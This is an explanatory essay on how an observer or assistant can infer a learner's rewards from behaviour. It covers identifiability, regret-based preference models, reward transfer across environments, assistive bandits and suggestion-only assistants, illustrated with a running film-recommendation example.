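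Even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is, behaviour in one group determines each agent's own rewards only up to potential shaping. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can recover these rewards up to a constant by seeing every agent in two groups, provided the groups differ enough in how they change the consequences of each action. One extra agent can be enough to form the two groups. In their experiments, the researchers also used inferred rewards to create altruistic agents, which sometimes behaved with hostility when the inference method hadn't separated agents' own rewards from their altruism.

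This theorem assumes that the learner follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β. If we assume only low regret, each new environment reveals only which action is best there, so the observer would need many environments to measure anything. For example, the observer could vary the chance that the sequel is available. The viewer in the earlier example prefers A when this chance is below about 29 per cent and B when it is higher, and the switching point gives one equation relating the rewards.

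### Asking the learner to compare two options

Instead of removing A, the service could ask the viewer whether they prefer B or C. A regret guarantee doesn't cover the answer, because a careless answer doesn't leave the viewer worse off. If the service then plays the film the viewer picks, the question becomes a menu of two films, and the guarantee applies again. Otherwise, the observer needs a model of how people answer.

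In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare two models of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour. The usual model is based on the sum of rewards, and the one they propose is based on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later taught people to use these models.

When people compare outcomes by total reward, their answers can fail to reveal even which action is best. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. Someone who always prefers the higher reward will rank the prize first, 0 second and −10 last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. Someone who judged choices by regret would prefer the better decision even when it turned out badly, so their answers would reveal which action is best.

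Tasks of variable length cause another problem. If each step towards a goal has a reward of -1, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it best never to arrive, but comparisons between stretches of equal length don't change, because both totals rise by the same amount. This is true even if people's answers are noisy.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers to all possible questions make the reward function identifiable under the regret model. However, they count a reward function as "identifiable" if the inferred rewards have the same set of optimal policies as the true ones. By this standard, the B-leaning and C-leaning viewers are equivalent, because both should always watch A. The theorem therefore guarantees no more about a single state than an observer could learn by copying.

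If the service asks the viewer to choose between B and C, both models predict that a viewer who leans toward B will usually choose it. If the viewer's answers follow the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds also show how strongly the viewer prefers B to C, up to the scale factor β.

If the viewer answers without noise, the service can measure the relative gaps between rewards by asking about gambles. Knox and colleagues point to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, in which choices between certain outcomes reveal only their order, while choices between gambles also reveal the relative gaps. The service could offer a choice between B and a surprise film, which is A with probability p and C otherwise. A B-leaning viewer is indifferent when p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.8, or p = 0.75, so B lies three quarters of the way from C to A. The milder viewer, with rewards (1, 0.9, 0.6), switches at the same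 point, so the scale remains unknown.

In Knox and colleagues' tests, the regret model predicted people's answers about a delivery game better than a model based on the sum of rewards. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less true where people have little expertise. A viewer who is still learning can report only their current estimates. If they have seen C once, on a bad evening, they may rank it last however often the service asks. Payments or a smaller catalogue, however, would give them a reason to watch it again.

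## When knowing the best action is enough, and when it is not

Removing films, paying viewers and asking them questions all take time or money, so the service should first consider what it needs the preferences for. If the same three films are on offer every evening, it needs only the favourite. An assistant (an observer that also acts on its guesses) can copy the viewer's last choice, and its total loss will be at most 1 + f(T). Knowing the favourite is also enough if B or C leaves the catalogue, because A is still the best film.

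Other changes are harder to handle. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that finding only the best action "might not be very useful in practice".

### A missing film, a price and a shared screen

If A leaves, the viewer loses 0.6 in reward each evening they watch the worse of B and C. If rewards are fixed and the viewer can try both films, they lose 0.6 only once. The hidden preference matters more when someone has to choose in advance. If the service must license either B or C for a whole year and picks the wrong one, the viewer loses 0.6 × 365 = 219.

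Suppose instead that A stays but has a price, measured in the same units as enjoyment. A B-leaning viewer should pay as long as the price is below 0.2, but the milder viewer with rewards (1, 0.9, 0.6) should switch to B once it passes 0.1. At a price of 0.15, the B-leaning viewer should pay for A and the milder viewer should choose B, although they rank the films in the same order. An assistant that took the B-leaning viewer's β to be twice its true value would wrongly advise against paying 0.15.

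The assistant also needs to know more than each person's favourite when two people share a screen. Suppose a B-leaning viewer watches with a friend whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8, 1). Playing either person's favourite, A or C, gives a total reward of 1.2, while B gives 1.6. If the first viewer is C-leaning instead, B gives only 1.0 and C is best, with 1.8. The favourites are A and C in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from them when to compromise on B.

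| What the assistant knows | What it can decide |
|---|---|
| The favourite | what to play while the favourite is available |
| The order of all the films | what to play from any smaller catalogue |
| The ratios of the gaps | whether to risk a surprise film |
| The gaps in money | whether a film is worth its price |
| The gaps on a scale shared by all viewers | which film gives a group the highest total |

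A regret limit guarantees only the first row.

### Rewards that have to work somewhere else

When choices move the learner from state to state, a guessed reward function can explain everything the learner did and still lead to bad choices after the environment changes. In the sequel example, an observer that credited tomorrow's enjoyment to tonight's films predicted the viewer's choice correctly until the service withdrew the sequel. Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to recover "robust" reward functions, which still produce the desired behaviour when an agent optimises them in a different environment. But when there are several states, their error measures compare the guess with the true reward function only in the environment where the learner acted.

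*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which an observer's guess about the reward is the opposite of the truth. An agent moves between two rooms, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step and the other nothing. Its actions have no effect on which room comes next in the first environment, and a tiny effect in the second. The agent follows a softened rule like Boltzmann choice, so it acts almost at random in both environments. An observer could therefore guess that the agent wants to avoid the room with the reward. This guess fits the agent's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second.

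In a third environment, the agent can stay indefinitely in the room that gives reward, and if it leaves, it returns one step later. An agent that perfectly optimised the guessed reward would leave at every opportunity and collect the true reward only half the time.

An observer that knew the agent's exact choice probabilities in the first two environments could avoid this mistake, because it would notice the tiny effect. With a limited number of observations, the effect disappears in the noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are. Each environment has its own set of potential-shaping changes. The angle θ between the two sets is small if watching the second environment adds little to watching the first. (Adding a constant to all rewards belongs to both sets, so they leave it out of the comparison.)

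Suppose that, under the guessed reward, the behaviour in both environments is within ε of optimal. An agent that optimises the guess in any new environment with the same states and actions then loses at most

constant × ε / sin²(θ/2)

Shrinking the angle from 60 degrees to 6 raises the multiplier on ε from 4 to 365. Under Boltzmann choice, the constant may grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. A second theorem shows that a reward learned in one environment still works in sufficiently similar ones.

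Both theorems require the agent to take every action with positive probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain without this condition, unless the observer makes other assumptions about the rewards. A no-regret learner that settles on one action is one of the difficult cases.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose which environment to watch the agent in. The observer first goes through the available environments in turn, then picks the one where the agent's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The method assumes that the agent already knows its rewards, that it follows a softened rule with a known degree of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

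Under these conditions, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Having more environments to choose from lengthens the first phase but doesn't slow this rate. In any other environment, there may be an additional loss that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments.

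Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from up to ten random environments with 20 states and five actions, then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, when the training environments all differed from each other by about the same amount and when the mix was more uneven.

| What the observer did | Equally different | Uneven mix |
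|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward, choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred a reward from all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied the agent in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward inferred from one environment did worse than plain copying. Inferring a reward helped only when the observer had seen several environments, and in the uneven mix it helped very little unless the observer chose those environments well.

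In another test, with 100 mazes, an observer that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The first observer often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary squares were all equally rewarding.

A Boltzmann learner meets the conditions of these theorems only as its estimates converge. Until then, its choices reflect both its preferences and the errors in its estimates.

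### A robot that helps a person who is still learning

An assistant that acts before the person has finished learning also changes what the person learns. In Chan and colleagues' assistive multi-armed bandit, the person suggests an option, the robot can replace it with another, and only the person sees the resulting reward.

Taking the person's most frequent suggestion works well if the person already knows the best option and only makes random slips. Let f* be the probability that the person suggests the best option, and f(a) the probability for an inferior option a. If these probabilities stay fixed and f* is the largest, the robot's expected total loss never exceeds

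Σ gap(a) / (√f* − √f(a))²

For a B-leaning viewer who knows the rewards and follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 5, this is about 3.3, no matter how long the robot continues. The same viewer choosing alone would lose 636 over 10,000 evenings. In this case, the robot only needs to know the best action.

The same rule can fail with a greedy learner, who always suggests the option with the best average so far. Suppose a familiar film is always worth 0.5, while a new one is worth 1 on 80 per cent of evenings and 0 on the rest. A greedy viewer starts with the new film. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is worth 0 that evening, in which case the viewer suggests the familiar film from then on. If the robot plays the most frequent suggestion and resolves ties in favour of the latest one, it plays only the familiar film after the first evening. The viewer then learns nothing more about the new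 film and loses 0.3 per evening on average. The expected loss therefore stays at or above 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per evening, however many evenings pass.

Chan and colleagues prove the general version of this result. The robot takes the viewer's suggestions as evidence of a settled preference, but they reflect a single bad evening.

A robot that allows for learning can help the same viewer. It replays every film from time to time, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise plays the film the viewer has suggested most often. For example, it could go through the films in turn on evenings numbered with perfect squares, which make up only 100 of the first 10,000. The viewer's averages then converge to the true values. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss goes to zero for any person who suggests the option with the best average more often than any other option. The robot doesn't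 need to know how much the person likes the other options, but it must keep playing them so that the person can learn this.

A person who does badly alone can still be a good partner. The viewer in the earlier example who repeats a film after a success and switches after a failure loses about 1,100 over 10,000 evenings alone. But the robot can infer every reward from this viewer's suggestions, so it can run any bandit algorithm. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the best possible learner. An efficient algorithm would lose only about 16 here according to the Lai–Robbins formula, which is reliable only over very long periods.

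The person's suggestions must carry enough information for this to work. If there are N options and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most q, the suggestions must contain at least

(1 − q) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. For four options and an error rate of 10 per cent, this is 0.8 bits.

Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Each success was worth 1. The robot was a neural network trained for one particular kind of person. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the person's total reward.

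| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the first kind of learner | Robot assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after success, switches after failure | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| A noisy relative of UCB | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
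| Gittins index, a near-optimal method | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The robot made results worse for four of the five learners when it ignored the fact that they were learning. Assuming the wrong kind of learner still helped in some cases, as the middle column shows, but made results worse in others. For the near-optimal learner, even the right model made results slightly worse, because that learner had little to gain from help and the robot's training was only approximate.

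The advantage of making informative choices also depends on whether the robot can overrule the person. In another version, the robot either acts itself or lets the person act, so every choice the person makes takes effect. This makes switching after each failure much less attractive. The trained robot first tried the options at random so the person could learn about them, then watched what the person chose, and finally took the option that seemed best.

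Lawrence Chan, the first author, has since judged that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and that the paper would have been stronger if it had applied the work to real human data. Chan still considers the main result to be that robots fail when they ignore learning, but finds the advantage of informative partners fairly obvious. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan writes that the original project covered more general environments, and that narrowing it to bandits removed most of what made it interesting. Chan adds that almost nobody in AI safety built on the paper, mainly because models in which a person and a machine act together were too hard to apply to large systems.

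*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who knows what they want in each round and an assistant that sees only the person's action before choosing its own. The person's action earns reward and also tells the assistant something about what they want, but the most rewarding action may be a poor signal. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms with which the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This problem is easier than Chan's because the person doesn't have to discover their preferences and the assistant sees the reward after each round.

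### Assistants that can only make suggestions

A film service can usually only make suggestions, which viewers may ignore. Even complete knowledge of the rewards is then not enough. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a small example, adapted here to films. A viewer can watch a reliable film worth 0.5 or start a series with two possible endings, one worth 1 and the other −1. The best plan is to start the series and choose the good ending. Without suggestions, the viewer watches the reliable film. If they did start the series, they would pick an ending at random.

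Suppose the assistant suggests the best action at each step and the viewer accepts each suggestion with probability α. With probability 1 − α, the viewer watches the reliable film. Otherwise they start the series, and the ending is worth α on average, because a viewer who ignores the second suggestion gets 1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

At α = 0.8 this is 0.74, but at α = 0.4 it is 0.46, less than the viewer would get alone. The suggestions help only if the viewer accepts more than half of them. An assistant that expected the viewer to ignore most of its suggestions would suggest the reliable film.

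Dieckow and Murena prove that an assistant never leaves the person worse off if it plans for what they will actually do, including when they ignore it. Such planning requires knowing how often the person accepts suggestions and what they do otherwise, which the proposed assistant estimates from their reactions. In a simulated navigation task where the person accepted at most 30 per cent of suggestions, it did about as well as an assistant that had this information from the start, and much better than one that always suggested the best action. Overestimating how often the person would accept did the most harm. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested the method on people.

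Sometimes it is best to make no suggestion. In a travel simulation reported in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a standard recommender left 39.7 per cent of the simulated travellers worse off and 43.8 per cent better off. Withholding suggestions when their benefit was uncertain reduced the share left worse off to about 31 per cent.

Good advice can leave a person who is still learning with less knowledge later. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an algorithm that can either make the most of what a person already knows or give them opportunities to learn. Giving them opportunities to learn may take longer to help but leads to better decisions in the long run, so the right balance depends on how quickly the person learns and how much the future matters. If a film service suggests A every evening, a viewer who follows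 its advice loses nothing while A is available. But if A becomes unavailable, the viewer won't know whether to try B or C, and the service won't be able to tell them.
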